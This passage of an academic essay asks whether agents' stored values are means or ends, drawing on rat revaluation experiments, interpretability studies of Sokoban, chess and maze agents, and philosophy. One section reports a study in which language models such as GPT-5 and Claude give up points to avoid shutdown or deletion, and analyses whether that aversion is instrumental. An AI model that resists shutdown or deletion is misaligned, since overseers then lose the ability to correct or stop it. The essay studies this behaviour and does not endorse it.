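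The source of the new value, 10, is harder to explain. Dayan and Berridge (2014) point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats remembered the salt only as nasty. The rats could not have found its new value by recalling an earlier taste, so their current bodily state must have supplied it.

### Actions that change only after a taste

In other experiments, rats did not adjust to a new need so easily. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats thirsty but not hungry, and gave them nothing for either action. The rats used the lever no more than the chain, although a planner that knew how good sugar water is for a thirsty animal would have favored the lever. But rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before training strongly favored the lever.

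Balleine found the same thing when rats went from hungry to full. Rats that had eaten the food only when hungry kept pressing the lever for it when full, as often as rats that were still hungry. When the lever delivered food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. An animal has to learn by direct experience how good an outcome is in its present state, a step that Balleine and Dickinson call incentive learning.

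Illness can have the same delayed effect. Balleine and Dickinson gave thirsty rats one session of pressing for sugar water, then one injection of lithium chloride. In the later test without sugar, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again since the illness. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that night from too much wine, then went to find more watermelon the next morning and felt ill only near the stalls.

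The rats in these experiments pressed the lever less after they had tasted the sugar again, away from the lever. They must therefore have known that pressing produced sugar and taken the sugar's value into account, rather than pressing out of habit. But the value they used was stored from the last time they had tasted the sugar.

This finding suggests that a planner may store more than single steps and a reward function. Unlike the planner at the fork, the thirsty rat seems to read a record of how good sugar water was when the rat was hungry. Its choice satisfies both clauses of the runtime test, because the rat reads a representation of the outcome's worth and links the lever to that outcome. But that worth can be as out of date as the key room's 9, so a planned action can rest on a cached value for the end itself.

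The rat's real end might be a pleasant taste or relief from thirst, with sugar water only a means to it. In that case, the number stored for sugar water is a cached instrumental value. The rat's planning stops at that number without consulting the end, so the lever press would not pass the runtime test after all.

Rescorla's rats, however, did not need a new taste. After a single pairing of the food with illness, they cut back on the action that had produced the food without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of how close the action was to the food. In Balleine and Dickinson's boxes, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. After devaluation, they pushed the flap less even without a new taste, but pressed the lever as before. Rescorla's boxes had no flap, so the action he measured was closer to the food than Balleine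 and Dickinson's lever press.

To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for sugar water, either a lever press and then a chain pull or the reverse. Half of the rats received an injection of lithium chloride straight after the session, and half received it six hours later, too late to turn them against the sugar water. In the test the next day, the rats injected straight after the session performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats became ill after the session, and some then tasted the sugar water again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but made no further difference to the second.

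So a rat can treat the same sugar water as bad when it is one action away and good when it is two actions away. No single stored number for the sugar water could produce both results.

### Two explanations

The salt experiment and the sugar-water experiment differ in several ways at once.

| | Salt lever | Sugar-water lever |
|---|---|---|
| What the rat does | nothing, because salt arrives anyway | presses, then goes to the drink |
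| How the outcome arrives | straight into the mouth as the lever retracts | after further steps |
| New need | salt | thirst |
| Does behavior change before a new taste? | yes | no |

The standard explanation relies on the first difference. Psychologists call a response Pavlovian if a cue triggers it regardless of its effect, and instrumental if the animal performs it for its consequences. Dayan and Berridge propose that animals have a model-based form of Pavlovian evaluation, in which a cue brings to mind a particular outcome and the current state of the body and brain determines its worth. Instrumental planning may instead base an outcome's worth on memories of tasting it, so the animal has to taste it again after its needs change for that worth to be updated. Balleine and colleagues explain their results similarly, attributing the action nearest the food to a Pavlovian process and the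 more distant one to the food's worth as the animal has experienced it.

Byrnes, who thinks the brain keeps correcting its value function throughout life, emphasizes the second difference. In his account, the brain also learns many smaller predictors of specific bodily reactions, such as those to an imminent taste of salt. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these predictions with the body's current needs.

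A change in need can then alter behavior by two pathways:

- The value function can give a different answer, because feelings such as thirst are among its inputs. This works only if earlier experience taught it what the outcome is worth in that state.
- The value function can stay the same while the innate circuits respond differently to a prediction of salt. This needs no experience, because evolution built in the rule that salt is good when the body lacks it.

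Byrnes attributes the salt result mainly to the second pathway. He thinks the sugar-water rats had to use the first, because predictions of bodily reactions fade quickly with delay, distraction and extra steps, while predictions of overall value reach much further. Dickinson's trip to the watermelon stalls fits this account, since the plan still attracted him from a distance and he felt nauseated only when the fruit was near. Byrnes has since added that some bodily predictions in people probably reach further than this example suggests.

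He also objects to calling the salt response model-based. An innate rule about salt is very different from a learned map of the world, even if both let an animal respond to a change without new learning. The objection matters for the runtime test because an innate circuit can respond to an outcome's current worth without planning.

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas shows that rats short of salt can press a lever more without pressing it to get salt. In Byrnes's simplified description, rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the experimenters made the rats short of salt and sealed the doors, both groups pressed more than they otherwise would have, but they pressed equally, even though the lever had opened the salt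 door for only one group. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that their general excitement led them to press the lever.

This result fits both explanations, since the cage can act as a Pavlovian cue. Experimenters could test between them by adding a delay and a distraction between the salt lever's appearance and the salt. Byrnes would then expect the lever's appeal to change much less when the rats first lacked salt, which the Pavlovian explanation alone gives no reason to expect. The experimenters would first have to check that the rats still avoided the lever in their normal state, because animals also learn less about a cue when a gap follows it.

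In the opposite experiment, an action would deliver salt straight into the rat's mouth. By Byrnes's account, rats that suddenly lacked salt should choose that action at once. If instrumental planning relies on remembered tastes, they should need to taste salt first. Balleine and colleagues' two-action experiments come close to this test, but a nearby lever or chain may also work as a cue. A single lever would avoid this problem if pushing it left gave salt and pushing it right gave water. The rat would see the same lever either way, so the sight of it alone could not explain an immediate preference for pushing left.

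The third difference, between salt and thirst, may also matter, because evolution may have built in stronger rules for some needs than for others. Byrnes also allows that the salt rats may have learned more than the experimenters assumed. They may have been slightly short of salt at some point and eaten slightly salty food, and their value functions may have generalized from that. Earlier experience may also explain a result with sugar water. When Shipley and Colwill used a weaker solution, thirsty rats favored the sugar-water action without any special experience. Dickinson and Balleine repeated this result and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives.

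## Signs of stored and computed value in trained networks

A table of values shows everything the agent stores. Neural networks are harder to classify, because the training method doesn't determine what a network does when it acts. Learning from reward without a model fills a table with cached values, but it can also produce a large network that works out where its actions lead, if doing so earns more reward. An end may then still affect the agent's choices, even though nobody built in a planner. Distillation leaves a similar doubt, since a network trained to copy a search may store the answers or learn to do some searching itself.

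### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone, over 250 million moves. The agent's network has an internal grid that matches the board, and it runs three rounds of computation before each move.

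They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. (Either answer could be "never".) Each probe received only the activity for one square and had 160 parameters, so it could hardly have worked out a plan itself. The probes predicted both facts far better than similar probes that received the board instead.

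Across the board, the decoded directions joined into routes between boxes and targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

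To test whether the plans affected the agent's choices, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they edited. It pushed a box along the long route in 56% to 81%. With random patterns of the same size, the agent took the long route in 28% to 34% of levels when walking and 4% to 32% when pushing a box.

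This is good evidence that the agent meets the derivation clause, because it puts a route together when it acts and then follows it. The experiments are weaker evidence about the end, because the edits changed the route but not the worth of the targets. Every training level rewarded boxes on targets, so the network never needed to represent the worth of that outcome. It may treat a target only as a place where routes begin, much as a goal-conditioned policy takes as input which outcome to pursue but not what it is worth. If the designers stopped rewarding boxes on targets, the board would look the same and the agent would keep planning routes to them. It may therefore be the opposite of the successor agent, which uses the food's current worth but looks up the way there.

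### A preference built into the search

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces how another network of the same design builds its plans. The network's internal grid has many layers, called channels, each with one number per square. Some channels hold future moves. For instance, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The weights between these channels extend a route by one square in the direction of travel, so they contain part of a model of how moves change the board. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it.

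When the researchers wiped what 59 of these path channels had carried over from earlier moves, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the path channels to stored action values, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the route with the higher numbers suppresses competing routes. But the numbers don't fall with route length, even though each move reduces the reward by 0.1, which should give longer routes lower values. The agent usually takes the shorter route because routes grow only a few squares per round, so the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

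The agent thus picks short routes without consulting the cost of a move. If the designers removed that cost, it would presumably still prefer short routes. So a single network can work out its route afresh each time and still have a fixed preference built into how it does so.

### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without the search that normally accompanies it. In some puzzles, the network's choice of move depended on internal information about the move it would make on its following turn. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processed more than one line of play, but the extent of this varied greatly between positions.

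A computed answer doesn't always control the action, however. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a way to find which move the same network would choose if it stopped after any given layer. In 8,648 puzzles, some earlier layer favored the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the part of the network that predicts the winner also rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose.

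Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shift the network's output toward safe play. When the researchers weakened the network's response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The search that the network was trained to copy would have given the winning move an average of 93% of the weight, so the network didn't copy the mistake from the search. More likely, caution works in ordinary positions and the network carries it over to rare positions where it doesn't.

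In these puzzles, a learned bias toward safety determines the network's move, despite its look-ahead. An observer who found only the look-ahead would wrongly conclude that the network chooses its move as a means to checkmate. Daw and colleagues' model of two controllers allowed for a similar conflict, in which an agent works out one answer and acts on another.

### Reading a goal and changing it

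A successful probe shows that some information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. A maze agent's activity could reveal where the goal is because the goal appears in the picture it receives. The probe may also pick up something that is only correlated with the information the network uses, and a large probe may compute part of the answer itself. These explanations become much less likely if researchers change the internal representation and the behavior changes to match. Researchers still need a control, because a large enough edit can change behavior just by disrupting the network.

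The Sokoban work shows how far the two kinds of evidence can differ. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the agent take a different move by editing its represented path. Edits based on a probe for the agent's movement succeeded 20.7% of the time, while direct edits to the path channels succeeded 53.2% of the time. The team concludes that the probes also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

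In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) changed a represented goal more directly. Their agent had learned to reach cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at a key junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

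They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well than moving the cheese, and poorly for places far from the agent's usual path to the corner, so the network must also use other information. Still, the experiment shows that the network's representation of the cheese's location helps determine where the agent goes. Like the Sokoban edits, the experiment doesn't test whether the network represents how good the cheese is.

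Language models can be harder to redirect. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid written out as text. Probes could recover roughly where the goal was, even in the largest grids. The researchers then replaced part of the model's activity, in one layer at a time, with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent had moved. The model's action changed in none of 456 attempts.

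Replacing the activity in all layers at once did change the action, but only when done at the grid's text or just before the answer. The first is close to showing the model a different grid and the second is close to giving it a different answer, so neither locates a goal inside the model. The failure of single-layer edits doesn't show that the goal is absent either, because the information may be spread over many layers, so that the unedited layers compensate for the edited one.

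### Numbers that resemble values in language models

Language models also contain signals that resemble the quantities in value learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 3 70B as it played a game of two successive choices, with its past choices and rewards in the prompt. A Q-learner that counted later rewards predicted the model's choices better than one that counted only immediate rewards. The study used a second network to separate the model's activity into simpler features. One feature correlated with the Q-learner's prediction error at 0.58, and the model played worse with that feature switched off. In a task without rewards, the study found features that resembled a successor representation. So a model trained to predict text may also learn something like cached values within a single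 prompt.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that under 1% of the numbers in a layer were enough to predict, before a model began answering a math question, whether its answer would be right. They call these numbers "value neurons". Setting the top 1% to zero in one early layer cut a model's accuracy on a math test from 75.2% to 37.0%. Zeroing a random 1% made almost no difference, and zeroing the value neurons barely affected the model's recall of facts.

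Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with unusually active ones. The result shows that the model's reasoning depends on these neurons, but not that the model uses them as a value. The neurons could predict success without affecting which line of reasoning the model follows. Researchers could test for a value more directly by raising the signal for one of two equally good lines of reasoning and checking whether the model then follows that line more often.

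### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether a language model stops seeking a means that no longer serves the end. They ran GPT-OSS-20B about 100 times on each of three kinds of grid. In the first, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the model had to fetch a key. It succeeded every time, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

Another grid had the key but no door, so the key was no longer useful. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. The remaining grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

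An ideal planner would ignore the key when there is no door. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games, compete with the goal in the prompt. If so, the model learned something like a cached value for keys in settings where they were useful and now applies it where they aren't.

But the pull toward the key could also come from the prompt, which explains that keys open doors and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open one. A model that gave this instruction too much weight would seek the key even without old associations. The model may also have misread the grid and thought it needed the key, in which case it would value the key as a means, but because of a false belief. A model that was merely unsure might also take the key as a precaution, especially on the grid where doing so did not lengthen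 the route.

The percentages also need a baseline. Some wasted moves would go toward any object by chance, so the 75% would be more informative if compared with the figure for an empty square in the same place. The model might also favor the route with the key for another reason, such as the route's direction.

Simple changes to the prompt would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could leave out the rules about keys, state that the grid has no doors, or call the object a spoon and give it the key's rules. If the key still attracted the model without the rules, and the spoon didn't attract it even with them, old associations would be the best explanation.

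### Telling a model that the game is ending

Another test for instrumental value is to remove the future in which a means could serve its end. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, asked eight language models to choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. In most versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as a shutdown, a chance of deletion or a temporary loss of the model's latest capabilities. The penalty's severity ranged from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

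A model might avoid a penalty only because the penalty would make it harder to earn points later. To test this, the researchers told the six models still available that this was the final round. A model that had avoided the penalty only for this reason should now choose 3 more often, because there were no later rounds for the penalty to affect.

Mikaelson and colleagues measured each model's sensitivity to a penalty with a regression coefficient. A negative coefficient means that the model chooses 3 less often as the penalty gets worse. When the penalty was a loss of capabilities, GPT-5's coefficient was −0.20 in the ordinary game (p = 0.00002) and −0.16 in the final round (p = 0.15), where it was no longer statistically significant. They take this as partial support for the idea that GPT-5's concern was instrumental.

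The support is weak because the coefficient barely moved. The estimate mainly became less precise, since the final-round test used only 10 answers per level instead of 50. The published p-values imply that the standard error rose from about 0.05 to about 0.11. Even if the coefficient had stayed at −0.20, the final-round p-value would have been about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The coefficient changed by 0.04, a third of the standard error of that difference, so chance could easily have produced the change.

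GPT-5's response to possible deletion changed more, from −0.37 to −0.23, which is about 1.8 standard errors. Yet the effect remained significant because it was larger to begin with, so Mikaelson and colleagues count it as evidence of a concern that isn't purely instrumental.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 3 less often in the final round, the opposite of what the instrumental explanation predicts. The severity at which it gave up the three points half the time fell from 4.6 to 2.9 for lost capabilities, from 4.5 to 3.5 for deletion and from 3.0 to 0.9 for shutdown. Claude Opus 4.1 responded clearly only to deletion, and its threshold hardly changed (0.50 and 0.47). Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses also changed little.

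These results are evidence against the idea that the models avoid shutdown only because of points in the game. But they don't show that the models dislike shutdown for its own sake. A model with a stored tendency to avoid the word "shutdown" would also keep avoiding it after the original reason was gone, as a well-trained rat keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food. A model might also expect a shutdown to prevent it from helping users after the game. And the words "final round" may have made the situation seem more serious, which could explain why Sonnet 4.5 became more cautious.

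The manipulation may not have worked, because the ordinary prompt never mentions later rounds. Some models may have treated the ordinary game as a single round too, in which case the new sentence removed no expectation of later rounds. A better test would compare runs where the prompt specifies 20 remaining rounds with runs where it specifies none, with the same number of answers in each group.

### Combining the tests

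Behavioral tests can't show what information a network used, and most of the internal edits described above changed a route or a location but not the value of an end. Researchers could learn more by combining both methods on the same network.

Suppose a network steers an agent through mazes like the two-route example. Its input includes a map and a display of how much food and water are currently worth. During training, the designers vary both the map and the display but leave out some combinations, so that the network can't pass the tests by repeating an answer it has already learned. They then stop its training and run three tests, starting each time from a maze in which the agent goes left for food:

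1. They lower the food's displayed worth to 0 and leave the map alone. This is a reward revaluation.
2. They restore the food's worth and swap the rooms' exits on the map. This is a transition revaluation.
3. They restore the original map and display, find the internal activity that tracks the food's worth, and edit it to match activity from mazes where the food is worthless.

In each test, the agent should turn right if it uses the changed information. For the internal edit, the researchers also need controls, such as random edits of the same size. If the agent doesn't turn right, they should check that the network registered the change before drawing conclusions, just as experimenters check that a rat now dislikes its food.

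| New worth | New exits | Edit to the food's represented worth | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| adapts | adapts | choice changes | The agent reads the end's worth and works out the route. |
| adapts | fails | choice changes | It reads the end's worth but relies on a stored route. |
| fails | adapts | no effect | It works out routes to a fixed target, as the Sokoban agent may. |
| fails | fails | no effect | It relies on a stored value or policy, or it values going left for itself. |
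| fails | adapts or fails | choice changes | It reads a stored worth that the new information didn't update. |
| adapts | adapts | no effect | The edit probably missed part of the representation. |

The pattern in the first row is strong evidence for planning but doesn't prove it, because even with some combinations left out, a network could learn a general rule that gives the right answer without working through the steps. Researchers could check for this by editing one step so that the network represents the key room as leading to water while the map still shows food. An agent that uses that step should then turn right.

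The tests can't distinguish a shortcut from an end in the fourth row. To do that, the researchers would have to turn learning back on and see whether the preference for the left path fades after several trips to the spoiled food.

With a language model, the researchers could describe the new worth or the new exits in the prompt. But a sentence can change more than they intend, as "final round" may have done, so they would need to word each change in several ways and include a control sentence of similar length that changes neither the end nor the route.

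## Five criteria for calling a stored value instrumental or terminal

Suppose researchers ran all of these tests on a network and found out exactly what it stores, what it reads and what it works out. They could still disagree about whether it values the key room as a means, because they might not agree on which of those facts matters. There are at least five criteria they could use:

- Runtime: a value is instrumental if the agent computes it from a represented end when it acts.
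- Origin: a value is instrumental if the agent learned it because of what the thing led to.
- Sensitivity: a value is instrumental if it would change when the end changed.
- Role: a value is instrumental if the agent passes through the thing on the way to something else, and terminal if the agent stays with it or piles it up.
- Degree: no value is simply one or the other, and the useful question is how easily the agent could replace it.

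For a planner, the key room counts as a means under the runtime, origin, sensitivity and role criteria. Once the agent stores its answers, these criteria no longer all give the same classification.

### Working it out at the moment of action

The best argument for the runtime test is that it identifies what guides the agent now. A planner turns left because it represents the food and a way to get there, whereas an agent with cached values turns left because 8.1 is more than 4.86. The second agent would turn left even if a programmer had typed the 8.1 by mistake. If the agent doesn't represent food when it chooses, it seems odd to say it chooses for the sake of food.

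A theory in moral psychology rests on a similar idea. In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) describes the psychologist Fiery Cushman's 2013 proposal that people judge actions with two systems. One is model-based, like the planner. The other, like the agent with cached values, is model-free, meaning that it learns from reward and punishment without a model of the world.

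In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Cushman's model-based system assigns pushing a positive value, because it saves five people and kills one. The model-free system assigns it a negative value, because pushing people has usually ended in injury or punishment, and this stored value doesn't reflect the five lives at stake. Most people think pushing him is wrong. On this theory, experience can make an action rewarding or aversive in itself.

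One of Cushman's experiments provides some evidence for such stored aversions. People pointed a fake gun at the experimenter or smacked a baby doll on a table. They knew these actions were harmless, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of stress. The actions were also more unpleasant to perform than to watch. If people had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have had a similar effect, so they seem to have been reacting to the action itself.

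Under the runtime test, an aversion like this isn't instrumental. Calling it terminal requires the further assumption that every value is one or the other, and two examples make this doubtful.

Ayars imagines Sam, who has coffee at the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Sam's stored value for visiting cafés drops sharply, and Sam can hardly bear to enter one again. Ayars uses the case to show that a stored aversion isn't yet a moral judgment, since Sam wouldn't think other customers were doing wrong. To judge an action wrong, Ayars suggests, people must also notice that it breaks a rule.

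Sam's case is an equal problem for the view that stored aversions are terminal. If Sam doesn't think about robbers at the café door, the aversion fails the runtime test. But Sam would probably be glad to lose it, and people don't usually feel that way about what they value for its own sake.

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* gives the other example. People start doing something for a reason and, after enough repetition, continue from habit, sometimes against their own considered preference. In Mill's words, we may "will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". Such a person isn't pursuing a further end and doesn't want the thing as an end either.

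A supporter of the runtime test can therefore hold that cached values aren't instrumental without calling them terminal. But this creates a third class of values, which needs its own account.

A more serious objection is that the test, which depends only on reasoning in the moment, groups together systems that work very differently. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) compares two neural networks. AlexNet learned to label pictures by receiving the correct label after each guess. DQN learned to play Atari games by Q-learning from changes in the score. Neither does much reasoning before it responds. But DQN may make a move because similar moves led to points later in the game, whereas AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

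A defender of the runtime test can reply that the two networks differ in how they learned, which the test was never meant to capture, and that searching forward is still special. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) would partly support this reply. It argues that reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search forward with a model are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". If so, the runtime test finds a real boundary between simpler and more sophisticated agents, but not between means and ends, because DQN has no model to search and still behaves instrumentally in Butlin's sense.

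Some writers argue that a model-free agent can act with intent, although people ordinarily take intent to involve planning and some grasp of cause and effect. If these writers are right, an agent can go left in order to get food without representing food at the fork. Something else must then connect the turn to the food, most obviously the agent's past or what the agent would do if the food changed.

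### Where the value came from

By Butlin's historical criterion, an output is instrumental if it results from a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and its function must be to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. Butlin is writing about outputs and agency, but the criterion extends easily to stored values. The agent's value of 9 for the key room is instrumental because learning raised it on account of where the room led. It stays instrumental after the designers freeze the network, because the network's choices still result from that learning.

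This view is attractive because it explains how a stored value can go wrong. A heart that stops pumping still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favored hearts that pumped. Similarly, when the food has spoiled and the agent keeps turning left, its stored value of 8.1 does not perform the function for which learning produced it. The runtime test cannot count this as a failure, because under that test the 8.1 never had anything to do with food at the moment of choice.

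A history of useful effects doesn't always create a purpose. In a standard counterexample that Butlin mentions, a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but nobody thinks the leak is there in order to poison people. Stored values can persist in a similar way. After the rooms' exits changed places, the agent kept too low a value for going right because that value stopped it from going right and finding the food. The error preserved itself, but the learning process didn't produce it for that purpose. A supporter of the origin criterion therefore has to say which histories count, and Butlin's answer is selection and learning from feedback.

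Two agents can learn their values in different ways and end up identical. Agent A learned while the key room led to food worth 10. Agent B learned in a building where the key room itself gave a reward of 9 and the trip ended there. Both store 9 for the room and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for going left, and we can suppose that everything else about them also matches. Under the origin criterion, the room is a means for A and an end for B. But no inspection could tell the agents apart, and if each were left to learn in the same building, they would change in the same way.

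Butlin discusses a related pair, a reinforcement learner and a second network trained to copy a record of everything the learner does. Even if the copy behaved perfectly, Butlin would not count it as an agent, because its training only compared each answer with the recorded one and could have taught it a list of random turns just as well. Instrumental value helps explain the copy's behavior, since it explains why the learner gave the recorded answers. For Butlin, though, that is only an interpretation of the data, whereas the original's learning algorithm is itself sensitive to where actions lead. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of a person, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

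Some properties depend on history alone. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, and the difference matters to a court even if no shopkeeper could detect it. Similarly, A's history matters to someone who wants to explain how A came to turn left, or to judge whether it is malfunctioning. But once someone knows what A stores, its history doesn't help them predict what A will do next.

A harder problem is that people seem able to turn means into ends. Mill observes that money is originally no more desirable than glittering pebbles, and that people want it only for what it buys. Through long association with those things, some come to want it for itself. They can want to own money more than they want to use it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for what it buys fade. Mill thinks people can come to love virtue in the same way, and he welcomes this.

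Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness, and so concluded that money becomes part of the miser's happiness. The philosopher G. E. Moore ridiculed this in "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are not part of anyone's pleasant feelings. Moore concluded that Mill had "broken down the distinction between means and ends" by confusing what people desire with what is worth desiring. This objection weakens Mill's case for hedonism but not his observation about misers, because a miser can desire money as an end even if it is worth having only as a means.

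The psychologist Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made such changes the basis of a theory of personality. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then run independently, and that any remaining bond is "historical, not functional". He compared this to a tree, which grows from a seed but no longer draws nourishment from it. One of his examples is a man who first goes to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. Another is a craftsman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money.

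If a value's origin decided whether it was instrumental or terminal, the banker's longing for the sea would still be a means to his dinner, which is absurd. The best reply is to consider only what has kept the value going recently. For the banker, that might be the pleasure of remembering the sea, in which case his longing has become an end or serves a new one. But this reply doesn't help with a frozen network, whose stored numbers stay the same only because nothing can change them. Supporters of the reply would have to look back to the network's training, which would mean giving up the restriction to the recent past.

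Allport's evidence also mixes possible habits with apparent desires. In one experiment he describes, researchers irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and the rats began to scratch and clean them. A month later the ears showed no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning them far more than usual. In other experiments, rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when they were full. These could be examples of what Mill calls habit, with no desire behind them. The banker, however, longs for the sea rather than just repeating an old routine, and Allport adds that such a longing can even grow as the need to earn a living recedes. The rats show that behavior can outlive its original purpose, but only cases like the banker's suggest that it has acquired a new end.

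Another practical difficulty is that we may not know where a person's value came from. Ayars doubts that the aversion to pushing someone off a footbridge comes from reward and punishment. If it did, people who had seen more pushing end badly should condemn the act more. But about 90% of people condemn it, including children as young as three, and researchers have found little or no difference between cultures. Boys see and use more physical force than girls, yet in a study of 8,778 volunteers, men were slightly more willing than women to accept sacrifices of this kind. People also object just as much when the pusher uses a long pole, which is an unusual way to hurt someone.

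Ayars allows that a small amount of experience, which nearly every child gets, might be enough to produce the aversion. The theory could then still be true, but researchers could no longer test it by comparing people whose later experience differs. Until someone settles the question, the origin criterion can't classify this aversion, which is one of the most thoroughly studied moral reactions.

### Whether it would change with the end

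Under the sensitivity criterion, a stored value is instrumental if changing the original end would change the value too. People examine their own motives in a similar way. Someone who wonders whether they want a promotion for the money can imagine the same job without the raise, and Yudkowsky suggested the same kind of question for values whose history people have forgotten. The criterion also handles reasoning done in advance, which is difficult for the runtime test. The traveler who chose the bus the night before still takes it as a means, because she would have stayed at home if her office had closed.

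However, the result depends on how much time and learning the agents get. Suppose the food spoils, and each agent has learned this but has not walked the route again.

| What may happen before the next choice | Agents that turn right |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | planner, successor representation |
| Enough replay of past trips | also value learners with replay |
| Three more trips down the left path | also value learners without replay |
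| Retraining by the developers | also frozen value functions and distilled policies |

The key room is a means for only two kinds of agent when there is no allowance, but for all of them when the allowance is unlimited.

An unlimited allowance for further training would also classify genuine ends as instrumental. If an agent gets a reward of 9 for standing in the key room and its designers remove that reward, further training will remove its preference for the room, even though standing there was an end for this agent. So a value isn't necessarily instrumental just because training can change it.

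A defender can fix this by keeping the room's own reward fixed, changing only what the room leads to, and measuring how much the room's value changes. The criterion can then divide up a mixed value as well as classify a pure one. For the planner that also liked the key room for itself, it would split the value of going left into an instrumental 8.1 and a terminal 1.8.

The repair works best when someone has written the reward function down. In a person, the two changes are hard to separate. Suppose a woman stops enjoying her favorite restaurant after the friend she always met there moves away. She may have liked the restaurant only for the company, or she may have liked it for itself and sadness about her friend may have spoiled the food. Nobody can remove the friend while holding her enjoyment of the restaurant fixed.

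A planner's choices can also stay the same when its values change. Suppose the left path leads to food worth 10 and, in the same place, shade worth 7. Going left is worth 0.81 × 17 = 13.77 to the planner. If the food spoils, this drops to 5.67, which is still more than the 4.86 for going right, so the planner still goes left. An experimenter who recorded only the turns would wrongly conclude that the planner had never valued the food.

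One way around this is to measure how much an agent values each state, as well as what it chooses. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tried this with language models in 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two outcomes. In one scenario, the first start led to the good outcome 70% of the time and the second 20% of the time. If a model values the good outcome at 10 and the bad one at 0, and values the starts only for what they lead to, the starts should be worth 7 and 2. A start that the model rated at 12 would fit badly, because no average of 10 and 0 comes to 12.

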